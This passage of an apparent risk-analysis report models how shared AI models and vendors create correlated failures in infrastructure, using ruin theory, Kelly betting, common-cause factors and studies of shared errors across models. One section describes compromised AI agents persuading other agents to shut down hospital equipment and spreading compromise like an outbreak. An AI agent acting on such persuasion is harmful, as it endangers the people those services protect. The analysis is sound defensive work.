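| Reserve (u) | Spare capacity, stocks, money, and staff who can work without the model | Reliance on the model can shrink the reserve |
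| Premiums (c) | The yearly gain from using the model | Operators may spend the gain |
| Claims | Damage from common shocks | Shocks are few and large, and the damage grows with the sector |
| Ruin | A loss greater than d | Nobody knows where the threshold lies |

The bound exp(−Ru/f) assumes that the reserve does not depend on the share. A utility that replaces its control-room staff with a model raises its income but loses its manual fallback. Its reserve falls as its exposure rises, so the bound understates the risk of a high share.

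Physical stores fit the model better. In *Sizing Storage for Reliable Renewable Integration*, Deulkar, Nair and Kulkarni (2019) analyse a wind or solar generator with a battery. The battery is the reserve, and ruin occurs when supply no longer meets demand. They calculate how the probability of ruin changes with battery size, so that an engineer can choose a size that meets a reliability target. But a control room does not regain experienced staff as easily as a battery recharges when the wind picks up.

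Insurers also rely on having many customers whose claims are mostly unrelated. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reports a warning from Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, that insurers may be able to absorb one customer's large loss but cannot easily price the linked losses that would follow the failure of an AI provider. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that this danger will grow quickly but rates it low or manageable for now, partly because insurers can exclude it from their policies, which a government cannot do with a risk to its own power grid.

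In the insurer's model, the size of a claim does not depend on the size of the reserve. Henshaw, Ramirez and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Insurance on Households Susceptible to Random Proportional Losses*, study losses that grow with wealth, as in the Kelly formula. Their households build up capital until a flood or an illness takes away a random proportion of it, and ruin means falling below the poverty line. An earlier paper had argued that the chance of ruin falls exponentially as starting capital rises, as in Lundberg's bound. Henshaw and colleagues prove that, for one common type of loss distribution, it falls only as a power of starting capital, which is far slower, so extra reserves give less protection when losses grow with wealth.

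They also derive a condition, corresponding to a positive growth rate in Kelly's sense, that separates households with a chance of escape from those certain to fall below the line. Pérez Marco (2014), in *On Pareto Theory of Circulation of Elites*, states the equivalent result for even-money bets, that ruin is almost sure above the stake at which growth turns into decline. In the worked example with a failure probability of 4 per cent, the growth rate turns negative at a share of about 50 per cent. A country above that share would eventually fall below any survival threshold, however large its initial reserve.

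### Heavy-tailed losses

Lundberg's bound works only if very large claims are rare enough. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of a large loss falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The equation that defines R then has no solution, as *Ruin Probabilities for Risk Process in a Regime Switching Environment* (2021) explains, so there is no bound of the form exp(−Ru).

Under the Pareto distribution, the usual example of a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance that a loss exceeds x is proportional to x^(−α). A lower tail index α means a heavier tail. For an insurer with Pareto claims and a large reserve u, the chance of ruin is roughly proportional to u^(1−α). *An INAR(1) Risk Model with by-claims applied to the PFAS issue* (2026) derives this result for a model of claims over PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals.

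With a tail index of 1.5, the chance of ruin is proportional to one over the square root of the reserve. Halving the share has the same effect as doubling the reserve, so it divides the chance of ruin by about 1.4. A chance of 19 per cent would fall to about 13 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent under Lundberg's bound. To divide the chance by ten, a regulator would have to cut the share to a hundredth of what it was.

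Ruin also comes with less warning when losses are heavy-tailed. According to *Efficient Simulation and Conditional Functional Limit Theorems for Ruinous Heavy-tailed Random Walks* (2010), it typically comes from a single huge loss, while all the other losses look normal. A regulator watching a sector's reserves would see nothing unusual until the year they ran out.

Blackouts seem to have heavy tails, although researchers disagree about how heavy. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* finds a tail index of about 1 for North America, so large blackouts contribute far more to total risk than small ones. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) reports that newer statistical methods point to an index above 1, and suggests that blackout sizes follow a Pareto law because city sizes do. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) finds that a power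 law describes only the largest failures, which make up at most 17 per cent of the total. These studies cover grid failures from ordinary causes. An AI failure that cut off the power would presumably do similar damage, but there is no comparable record of AI failures.

The Pareto calculation overstates the risk in one respect, because it puts no upper limit on losses and no blackout can be larger than the whole grid. If a failure harms only the services that use the model, a model with a 15 per cent share cannot disable more than 15 per cent of the sector, however heavy the tail. A sector that can survive such a loss can then survive any single failure. If the damage spreads to other services, the model's share no longer limits the loss, so a cap works best when barriers separate the services that use the model from those that do not.

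### Growth with a limit on the chance of ruin

The survival limit rules out ruin from a single failure without considering growth. Busseti and colleagues combine the two aims. They look for the bets that grow fastest while keeping the chance of ever falling a given distance below the starting wealth under a chosen level. The exact problem is very hard, so they replace the limit with a stricter condition that a computer can handle easily. For deployment share, the condition is

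(1 − p)(1 + bf)^(−k) + p(1 − af)^(−k) ≤ 1

Here k is ln β / ln(1 − d), and β is the highest acceptable chance of ever losing more than d. This is Lundberg's argument again, with the logarithm of wealth as the reserve and k in place of R.

In a test with a choice among 19 risky bets and 10,000 simulated runs of 100 rounds, Kelly bettors fell more than 30 per cent below their starting wealth in about 40 per cent of the runs. Bettors who used the condition to keep this chance below 10 per cent lost that much in about 7 per cent of the runs. Their growth rate was 0.043 a round, compared with 0.062 for full Kelly. The method also beat fractional Kelly at the same level of risk, though the two did equally well in a second test. For a single bet with two outcomes, the constrained stake is always a fraction of the Kelly stake, so the method calculates the fraction that a bettor would otherwise choose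 by rule of thumb.

Suppose the government in the worked example wants less than a 10 per cent chance that the sector ever falls more than 15 per cent below its starting value. At a failure probability of 3 per cent, k is about 14 and the largest permitted share is about 9 per cent, roughly a seventh of the Kelly fraction. The table compares this with the other rules.

| Rule | Share | Loss in one failure | Growth rate |
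|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly fraction | 62% | 37% | 0.39% |
| Survival limit | 25% | 15% | 0.24% |
| Survival of two quick failures | 13% | 8% | 0.13% |
| Risk-constrained Kelly | 9% | 6% | 0.10% |

*The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule* (Nielsen, 2013) describes another way to stay above a permanent floor, which is to apply the Kelly fraction only to the capital above it. If the floor is 15 per cent below the present value, the share is 62 per cent of 15 per cent, or about 9 per cent again. The match is a coincidence, since a different β would have given a different figure. Under this rule the share rises as the sector grows away from the floor and falls after each failure. A sector close to the floor can take hardly any risk, so it hardly grows and may stay there for a very long time.

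Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth*, study a bettor who must choose in advance one fraction of wealth to stake on every bet. If the bettor's wealth falls to a set boundary, the game ends and the bettor receives a fixed sum lower than the boundary. They prove that when wealth moves continuously and could reach the boundary in the time available, the best stake is always below the Kelly stake. For an even-money bet with a 55 per cent chance of winning, the Kelly stake is 10 per cent of wealth. Over a very long game, the best stake is about 6.8 per cent if the boundary is at 37 per cent of starting wealth, and about 8.3 per cent if it is at 14 per cent.

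The best stake can exceed Kelly's in one narrow case, when wealth moves in jumps, the boundary is close and the residual sum is only slightly below the boundary. In one example, the boundary is 100 and the residual sum is 90. A bettor with 105 who stakes 22 per cent and loses would have about 82, but receives 90 instead. The residual sum covers about 8 of the loss, which makes a larger bet more attractive.

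Zhang and colleagues compare this to limited liability but warn against taking the comparison too far, because their model has no lenders. A utility close to bankruptcy that expected a government rescue would have a similar reason to rely too heavily on one cheap AI model. The country as a whole has nobody to cover its losses, so the exception gives a regulator no reason to raise the cap. It does suggest that companies might choose higher shares than the public would want.

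### The precautionary argument

Taleb and colleagues would reject any chance of ruin, including 10 per cent. They argue that the harm from ruin continues for ever and is therefore infinite. Multiplying infinite harm by any probability above zero gives infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. So they reject cost-benefit analysis for such risks and require whoever proposes the activity to show that it is almost certainly safe.

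They apply this rule only to harm that could spread through a whole system and be irreversible. In reply to the complaint that it would stop people from crossing the road, they point out that one pedestrian's death does not cause others. They exempt small-scale nuclear energy because an accident would do local damage, but would apply the rule to large-scale use. They also apply it to genetically modified crops, which can spread uncontrollably and which farmers plant as monocultures. They cite the nineteenth-century potato famine as an example of the danger of monocultures.

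The paper does not discuss AI, but one model running a country's infrastructure is much like a monoculture. The paper's treatment of nuclear energy suggests a survival limit, under which each model may do only as much of the work as keeps its failures local. Taleb and colleagues also favour spreading exposure equally over unrelated sources of risk, and reducing total exposure when the sources are related.

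The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that strong versions of the principle fail because every option carries risks, including doing nothing, so a rule against creating risks forbids everything and "leads in no direction at all". Taleb and colleagues reply that he overlooks the difference between local harm and global ruin. Their reply is convincing when only one of the options could cause ruin. If both could, the expected harm is infinite either way, and the only way to choose is to compare the probabilities of ruin, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

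Infrastructure could present such a choice. Suppose a grid without AI had a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of a ruinous cyberattack, and a grid defended by AI had a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of ruin from all causes. A cautious government would choose the AI. Taleb and colleagues reject a similar argument, that the world needs genetically modified crops to prevent famine. They liken it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, because hunger has simpler remedies, such as turning less corn into fuel. AI-assisted attacks may not have a remedy simpler than AI defence.

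Protection can itself be dangerous for those with little to spare. Henshaw and colleagues find that insurance lowers the risk of poverty for richer households but can raise it for those just above the poverty line, because of the premium. A struggling water company that had to pay for a second AI vendor might be in the same position as the poorer households. A cap is still easier to defend against Sunstein's objection than a ban, because operators that have to leave one model can move to another.

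The claim that ruin is infinitely bad also depends on giving the distant future full weight. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a planner who weighs faster growth from AI against the risk of human extinction. If the planner discounts the future, counting later benefits for less, the early gains may outweigh the loss even if extinction is certain in the end. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, losing all future income is as bad as losing about 33 years of present income. That loss is enormous but finite, so a small enough risk of it could be worth taking. Many people would object to discounting the lives of later generations, and for them the argument of Taleb and colleagues remains more persuasive.

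### Whether a collapse would be permanent

Most AI failures would fall far short of ruin. If the only harm were the missing service, an outage would have to last about seven months to remove 60 per cent of a year's value. A two-day outage would remove about half a per cent. With a loss fraction that small and d at 15 per cent, the survival limit is far above 100 per cent, so ordinary outages do not justify a cap on these grounds.

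A failure becomes much more serious if it does lasting damage. Attackers who took over a grid's control model might use it to wreck transformers that take many months to replace. A long blackout could exhaust the fuel for hospital generators and then stop the water pumps. If the operators had forgotten how to run the system by hand, a fault that once took hours to repair might take weeks. Each of these raises the loss fraction or lowers the loss the country can survive.

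Insurance mathematicians have also studied companies that can survive for a time with negative reserves. *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (Aurzada and Buck, 2019) analyses a broad class of such models and compares the chance of ruin with that in the classical model. In Parisian ruin, a well-known version, a company fails only if its reserve stays negative for longer than a set period. Similarly, a hospital on generator power can cope with a power cut that ends before the fuel runs out. For infrastructure, a threshold that combined the size of a loss with its duration would be more realistic than a single value of d.

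Nielsen's traders face both temporary and permanent limits. A trader who loses 10 per cent in a month may have to stop trading until the next month, whereas one who loses about 25 per cent in a year loses the job. Reaching the monthly limit means missing only some opportunities, and a trader can almost ignore that limit when the month is nearly over. Dismissal justifies much more caution, because the trader would lose all future earnings.

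At a failure probability of 3 per cent, a country that could restore any service within days could reasonably choose a share near the Kelly fraction of 62 per cent, while one that might never recover would have reason to stay near 9 per cent. Governments can influence which position they are in. If spare transformers and regular practice at manual operation doubled the loss the sector could survive, from 15 to 30 per cent, the survival limit would rise from 25 to 50 per cent.

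## Why splitting the work among vendors may not spread the risk

A sector that can survive losing up to 25 per cent of its work could hand all of it to AI by dividing it equally among four vendors, provided that the vendors fail at different times. But they may rent the same data centre or build on the same open-source code, in which case one event can stop several of them at once.

### The common-cause model

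Suppose that each of the four vendors has a 3 per cent chance of failing each year. If the failures are independent, all four fail in the same year less than once in a million years (0.03⁴), and at least one fails in about 11 per cent of years.

Nuclear engineers do not estimate the chance of losing every backup by simply multiplying the individual failure probabilities. A reactor may have several very reliable backup pumps, but one flood or one mistaken maintenance procedure can disable them all. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014) says that common-cause failures defeat redundancy, and that diversity reduces them but never eliminates them.

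The usual way to allow for such failures is the beta factor, which the engineer Karl Fleming introduced and which is still the default in safety standards, according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026). It is the fraction of each component's failures that disable the whole group rather than that component alone. Applied to AI vendors, it is the shared fraction (s), the fraction of each vendor's failures that affect the other vendors at the same time.

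A shared shock then hits every vendor with probability sp each year. In years without one, each vendor can still fail separately, with a probability q that keeps its total failure probability at p:

q = (p − sp) / (1 − sp)

The chance that all n vendors fail in the same year is

sp + (1 − sp)qⁿ

Each extra vendor makes the second term much smaller but leaves the first unchanged. If one tenth of each vendor's failures are shared, sp is 0.3 per cent and q is about 2.7 per cent. All four vendors then fail together about once in 330 years, some 3,700 times as often as if their failures were independent. The chance that at least one fails falls only from 11.5 to 10.7 per cent, so a regulator who counted ordinary failures would struggle to tell shared failures from independent ones.

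The table gives the average number of years between failures of every vendor at once.

| Vendors | No shared failures | s = 1% | s = 10% | s = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 850 | 270 | 66 |
| 3 | 37,000 | 3,100 | 330 | 67 |
| 4 | 1.2 million | 3,300 | 330 | 67 |

At a shared fraction of 10 per cent, adding a second vendor makes total failure about one-eighth as likely. A third helps slightly, and a fourth makes almost no difference. Beyond that point, a regulator would achieve more by reducing what the vendors have in common than by adding another vendor.

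### How large the shared fraction might be

Lagos and Ávila report that beta factors for well-designed backup equipment are typically between 1 and 10 per cent, and higher when the components share their surroundings, design or maintenance. Engineers who lack data can estimate the beta factor from a checklist. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) applies one such method to digital control systems in nuclear plants. The analyst grades a system on eight features, adds up the points and divides by 51,000. The resulting beta factor ranges from 0.1 per cent for a system with the best grade on every feature to 30 per cent for one with the worst.

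The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also has a database of real common-cause failures, which Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*. In one category of motor-driven pump failures, about 1.1 per cent of failures in a pair disable both pumps. The figure depends on the cause, rising to 1.9 per cent for human error and 3.5 per cent for environmental causes such as fire or debris. It also varies widely between types of equipment, so nobody can safely apply a figure for pumps to strainers, let alone to AI.

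Even the nuclear industry finds the estimates difficult. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) says that engineers generally know a lot about a component's total failure rate but very little about how often components fail together. The data are also getting scarcer as plants get safer. The database recorded about 33 common-cause events a year in 1997–2001 but about three a year in 2017–2020, and Ma and colleagues expect this shortage to make future estimates harder.

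AI vendors have no such database. Many of them depend on the same few cloud companies, so a shared fraction at or above the top of the usual range seems more plausible than one near the bottom. Researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistakes, but the shared fraction would also have to cover outages, attacks and bad updates.

Ma and colleagues separate two problems that people often confuse in digital systems. In one, several copies of software that do the same job all fail from one cause. In the other, a single digital system fails and takes down all the equipment it controls. They would treat the second as an ordinary dependency and write it directly into the risk model. If a grid operator, a hospital group and a bank all rent one AI model, its failure affects all three, so the analyst doesn't need to estimate what fraction of failures they share. That estimate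 matters when they rent different models.

### The Kelly criterion with two vendors

The earlier Kelly example had one vendor, a yearly gain of 3 per cent, a loss fraction of 60 per cent and a failure probability of 3 per cent. Suppose now that two vendors divide the work equally. Let F be their total share of the sector, so that each has a deployment share of F/2. There are three kinds of year:

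- If neither vendor fails, the sector grows by a factor of 1 + bF.
- If one fails, half of the exposed value grows and the other half suffers the loss, so the factor is 1 + (b − a)F/2.
- If both fail, the factor is 1 − aF.

With P₀, P₁ and P₂ as the probabilities of no failures, one failure and two failures, the growth rate is

G(F) = P₀ ln(1 + bF) + P₁ ln(1 + (b − a)F/2) + P₂ ln(1 − aF)

The common-cause model gives P₂ = sp + (1 − sp)q². Because each vendor still fails with probability p, P₁ is 2(p − P₂), and P₀ is 1 − P₁ − P₂. The best total share is the value of F that maximises G, capped at 100 per cent.

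| Shared fraction (s) | Best total share | Share per vendor | Growth rate at the best share | Growth rate at full deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 50% | 0.69% | 0.69% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 39% | 0.51% | 0.44% |
| 1 | 62% | 31% | 0.39% | 0.12% |

In the last row the vendors always fail together, so the result is the same as with one vendor. In the first row they fail independently, and the growth rate is nearly twice as high. The average yearly gain at full deployment is 1.11 per cent in every row. Growth differs because, with independent vendors, the sector loses 28.5 per cent of its value in a typical failure under full deployment instead of 60 per cent, and smaller losses do less damage to compound growth.

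Under the Kelly criterion, the best total share stays at 100 per cent until the shared fraction reaches about 15 per cent. Below that level, the criterion supports using two vendors but gives no reason to limit their total share. Adding vendors also improves growth more than it reduces the chance of total failure. At a shared fraction of 10 per cent, moving from two vendors to four raises the growth rate at full deployment from 0.69 to 0.87 per cent, because most failures still affect only one vendor.

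The Kelly formula still does not account for ruin. At a shared fraction of 10 per cent, its optimum is full deployment, even though both vendors would fail together about once in 270 years, destroying 60 per cent of the sector's value.

### The survival limit with several vendors

When four vendors each have a 25 per cent share, the sector loses 15 per cent if one fails, which is the most it can survive. If two fail in the same year, it loses 30 per cent. Even when vendors fail independently, at least two fail in the same year about once in 190 years.

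A lower cap would make such coincidences very rare. Suppose no vendor may have more than 5 per cent of the sector, so full deployment takes 20 vendors, and the sector can survive the loss of any five. If the vendors fail independently, six or more will fail in the same year only about once in 50,000 years.

If one tenth of their failures are shared, however, all 20 fail together about once in 330 years, and the sector loses 60 per cent of its value. Lowering the cap to 1 per cent and using 100 vendors would make no difference. A shared shock costs aF, and F is the total AI share, however many vendors divide it. To survive the shock, the sector has to satisfy

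F ≤ d/a

The same survival limit now applies to all the vendors together. The total AI share may not exceed 25 per cent, which leaves about 6 per cent for each of four vendors.

Whether a government needs this stricter limit depends on how likely the shared shock is. To keep the 30-year chance of ruin below 1 per cent, the annual chance must stay below one in 3,000. With a failure probability of 3 per cent a year, shared shocks alone would exceed that limit once the shared fraction passed about 1.1 per cent, which is near the bottom of the range for well-designed backup equipment. At a shared fraction of 10 per cent, the chance of a shared shock within 30 years is almost 9 per cent.

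The alternative to limiting the total AI share is a better fallback, which reduces the fraction of the exposed value lost in a shock. If the fallback cut that loss from 60 to 15 per cent, full deployment would be survivable. If it cut the loss only to 30 per cent, the total AI share could be as high as 50 per cent. The fallback has to work without any of the vendors that the shock disables. A hospital, for example, would need staff who can sort patients themselves, or some simpler software, and not just a second AI model.

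A cap on each vendor would still be useful alongside such a limit. When the shared fraction is 10 per cent, the other 90 per cent of each vendor's failures are separate, and the cap limits how much damage they do.

### The floor under the worst losses

Nagaraj and Lee find a floor under the losses of agents that share a model, and it has a similar cause. The floor applies to expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases (the worst 5 per cent in their numerical example). In that example, a common shock has a 3 per cent probability and does one unit of harm to every agent. Each agent also causes random harm of its own, which is independent of the other agents and averages 0.15 units.

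As the number of agents grows, their separate harms average out. Average harm per agent settles at 0.15 in an ordinary period and 1.15 when the shock comes. Out of every 100 periods, the worst five consist of three with the shock and two without, so expected shortfall approaches

(3 × 1.15 + 2 × 0.15) / 5 = 0.75

The average loss over all periods is only 0.18, but adding agents cannot bring expected shortfall below 0.75 because every agent suffers the same shock. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 2,048 agents and obtained an expected shortfall of 0.752. Without the common shock, adding agents lowers expected shortfall towards the average loss of 0.15.

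In general, let M be the harm from the shock, p its probability, μ the average separate harm and w the fraction of cases that count as the worst. If p is no greater than w, the floor is

Mp/w + μ

The figures are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee write for themselves and not for the Federal Reserve.

The example has one model, but the same arithmetic can be applied to many vendors. Suppose the agents use many different models, each with a 3 per cent chance of failing, and one tenth of those failures are shared. Separate model failures now average out as well, and expected shortfall drops from 0.75 to about 0.24, not far above the average loss of 0.18. By this measure, splitting the work removes most of the excess risk.

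Splitting the work offers less protection against rarer events. In the worst 0.3 per cent of cases, the average loss is 1.15 whether the agents share one model or use a thousand, because those cases are the shared shocks. Splitting the work makes a complete failure ten times rarer but does not reduce the loss when one happens. A regulator who judged the vendors by the worst 5 per cent of outcomes would see a great improvement, but one worried about ruin would have to look at rarer outcomes.

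Agents can also create a common risk by reacting to one another, even if they all run different models. Nagaraj and Lee give an example in which no two agents share a model, but each agent's harm rises by 10 per cent of its peers' average harm in normal times and by 60 per cent under stress. The average harm is then 0.17 normally and 0.38 under stress. If stress has a probability of 3 per cent, expected shortfall is 0.29, which is 0.12 above the average loss of 0.17. Using more varied models would not reduce this gap. Dividing the agents into groups that experience stress independently would reduce it, but only slowly, to 0.02 with 16 groups and 0.01 with 64.

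This example depends on agents copying one another more under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture. They cite a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed their own information in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, while finance professionals did so in 46 to 51 per cent. The result suggests that the models have a weak tendency to copy in ordinary conditions, but the experiment did not test behaviour under stress.

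### Average correlation and failure in the extremes

The correlation coefficient, the most common measure of whether two things move together, is zero for independent quantities and one for quantities that move in perfect step. For two vendors with a shared fraction of 10 per cent, the correlation between their yearly failures is about 0.1. With four such vendors, this correlation, which most people would call weak, raises the frequency of total failure from less than once in a million years to once in 330 years.

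Two groups of vendors can have the same pairwise correlation but very different risks of all failing at once. In the common-cause model, a shared shock is rare and disables every vendor. Suppose instead a milder shock arrives about three times in ten years and disables each vendor with a probability of 10 per cent. Each vendor still fails in about 3 per cent of years, and any two still fail together about once in 330 years, but all four fail together only about once in 33,000 years.

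Whether the milder shocks are safer depends on how many vendors a sector can lose. A single mild shock disables two or more of the four vendors about once in 64 years, compared with once in 330 years when shocks are rare and total. A sector that can run on any one vendor is safer with the milder shocks, while a sector that needs at least three is safer with the rare, total ones. A regulator who knew only how often pairs of vendors fail together could not tell which kind of shock they faced.

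Lagos and Ávila found the same problem in larger systems. They compared six models of shared failure in a 30-component system, all of which set the beta factor between any two components at 20 per cent. The first failure disabled between 1.24 and 6.0 components on average, depending on the model.

Correlation is also a weak measure because it mostly reflects ordinary conditions. Two vendors might both make more small errors during busy office hours, so their error rates would be strongly correlated even though nobody would be in much danger. Two other vendors might have unrelated everyday errors but use the same security certificate, and both would stop working when it expired. *Asymptotic independence and support detection techniques for heavy-tailed multivariate data* (2019) constructs a mathematical example of this kind, in which correlation overstates a trivial risk and understates a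 potentially catastrophic one.

Statisticians therefore use a separate measure, the coefficient of tail dependence. *Non-linear dependences in finance* (2013) defines it as the probability that one quantity takes an extreme value given that the other has, in the limit of ever rarer extremes. A coefficient of zero means that the most extreme events hardly ever coincide, while 0.6 means that they coincide three times out of five.

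High correlation does not guarantee any tail dependence. Many risk models link quantities with a Gaussian copula, which gives them the same dependence as variables that follow a joint bell curve. The tail dependence coefficient is then zero for every correlation below one. *Measuring and Analysing Marginal Systemic Risk Contribution using CoVaR* (2012) concludes that the Gaussian copula is a poor tool for systemic risk because it makes losses at two institutions look independent far enough into the tail.

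Data from ordinary times may not reveal the mistake. In *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences*, Malevergne and Sornette found that the Gaussian copula fitted most pairs of currencies and major stocks. But they often could not rule out the Student copula, which, unlike the Gaussian, has tail dependence. They warn that anyone who blindly used the Gaussian copula could miss up to three in five extreme events that occur together.

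A regulator of AI vendors would have much less data than a currency trader. If a shared shock comes once every 330 years on average, there is a 97 per cent chance that ten years of records will contain none. Those records could include thousands of small errors, with a reassuringly low correlation between them, and no sign of the shock. The regulator would learn more by asking what the vendors have in common and what would happen if that shared element failed.

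### Failures that spread from one agent to another

A failure can also begin in one place and spread. An attacker who takes over one AI agent might use its passwords to reach others. Nagaraj and Lee model this as a random network in which each compromised agent has a chance of compromising each agent it is connected to. The spread depends on the branching ratio (B), the average number of further agents that each compromised agent compromises at the start of an outbreak.

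If B is below one, each round of the outbreak is smaller than the last and it soon dies out. If B is above one, the outbreak can grow until it has reached a fixed fraction S of all the agents. An agent escapes only if none of its compromised neighbours passes the problem on. When a fraction S of agents is compromised, an average agent receives BS such transmissions, and the chance of receiving none is e^(−BS). The fraction that escapes is 1 − S, so

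S = 1 − e^(−BS)

A large outbreak reaches about 31 per cent of the agents at a branching ratio of 1.2 and about 80 per cent at a ratio of 2. The exact threshold would differ in a real network, where some agents have far more connections than others, but Nagaraj and Lee expect the sudden change from small outbreaks to large ones to remain.

Dividing the agents into m isolated segments of equal size limits an outbreak, because it cannot leave the segment where it begins. It can reach at most S/m of all the agents, where S is the share it would reach without segments. At a branching ratio of 2, the largest outbreak falls from 80 per cent of the agents to 20 per cent with four segments and 5 per cent with 16. The outbreak is just as severe inside its segment, but the other segments keep working.

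This protection depends on the outbreak starting in a single segment, which is a reasonable assumption for an accident. An attacker can start outbreaks in several segments at once. Starting in k segments compromises up to kS/m of the agents, and starting in all of them brings the total back to 80 per cent. Suppose a sector has 16 segments, can survive a 15 per cent loss, and loses 60 per cent of the value handled by each compromised agent. It would survive an attack on five segments but not on six.

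Segments therefore help against an attacker only if each one is separately difficult to enter. Nagaraj and Lee recommend separate passwords, identity systems and suppliers for each segment. If the same administrator account opens all 16 segments, the division offers almost no protection against an attacker who steals that account.

AI agents may also spread a failure by persuading one another. A compromised agent at a grid operator could send a hospital's agent a plausible request to shut down some equipment, and the hospital's agent might use its own legitimate permissions to do it. If persuaded agents can then compromise others through either technical connections or messages, the branching ratios of the two routes add up. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, technical connections have a branching ratio of 0.8, which is safe alone, and messages add 0.4. The total of 1.2 is enough for an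 outbreak that reaches 31 per cent of the agents. If messages alone have a branching ratio above one, dividing the technical network into any number of segments does not contain the outbreak. Operators would also have to restrict which agents can message each other.

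## Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

A country that divides its essential services among several AI vendors relies on their models failing at different times. Software engineers once made a similar assumption about programs written by separate teams, until an experiment in 1986 cast doubt on it. Recent tests of AI models mostly find that they share more mistakes than chance would produce, but researchers disagree about the cause and about whether better models are more alike.

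### Programs from separate teams

N-version programming aims to make software very reliable, using an idea borrowed from hardware. Several teams write the same program without talking to each other, and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority answer. If each of three programs fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, the majority is wrong on about three inputs in a million.

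In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Working separately, students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million test cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

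Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from California also failed in all of those cases. If the two had failed independently, they would probably have had no failures in common.

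The students made mistakes in the same difficult places, though they had not copied from each other. For example, more than one of them tested whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring an angle. Either zero or 180 degrees would show that they do, but these students checked for only one of the two. About half of the faults occurred in at least two programs.

The experiment covered a single problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but did not claim that it never works. Some supporters of the method still criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had described it inaccurately.

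### Programs from AI models

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. Of these, 27 made no mistakes in a million further tests. Two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

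Most of the shared failures came from one geometry error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs, from several vendors, measured the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different agents, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. The choice of vendor still mattered, because none of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the entry tests failed afterwards.

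Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68 per cent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 per cent of single programs. They consider this strong evidence that voting is useful. However, the groups that failed averaged about 416 failures each, almost the same as the worst group's 419. Voting removed the isolated mistakes, including those of one program that failed 10,469 times, but not the mistakes that two of the three programs shared.

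Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks. They had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, and discarded programs that failed a few basic tests. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24 per cent of the possible improvement.

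Some pairings did much better, such as groups that combined OpenAI's GPT-OSS with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which achieved 69 per cent of the possible improvement. But no pair was more reliable than the best single model, which scored 0.98, while the best pair scored 0.97. An operator who added a weaker model for variety could therefore make the system less reliable.

On extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed, 72 per cent of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would produce, compared with 66 per cent on ordinary inputs. Part of this difference may arise because there were about twice as many extreme tests, which makes an overlap easier to detect. If the pattern is real, it is a concern for infrastructure, where the most serious failures are likely to occur in unusual conditions.

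Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. Programs that failed on different inputs often contained the same underlying error. A regulator who saw two models fail on different days might therefore wrongly conclude that they had different weaknesses.

### Wrong answers on benchmarks

Much of the other evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. For each pair of models, it looked only at the questions that both got wrong. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models guessing at random would have chosen the same one a third of the time. The models chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

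Kim and colleagues found the same pattern among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have produced a match about 13 per cent of the time, since most questions had nine wrong answers. Matches were more common between models from the same company or with the same basic design. They were also more common between more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for company and design.

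A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. If the two models have an undisclosed common origin, a customer would have gained almost no extra protection by renting both.

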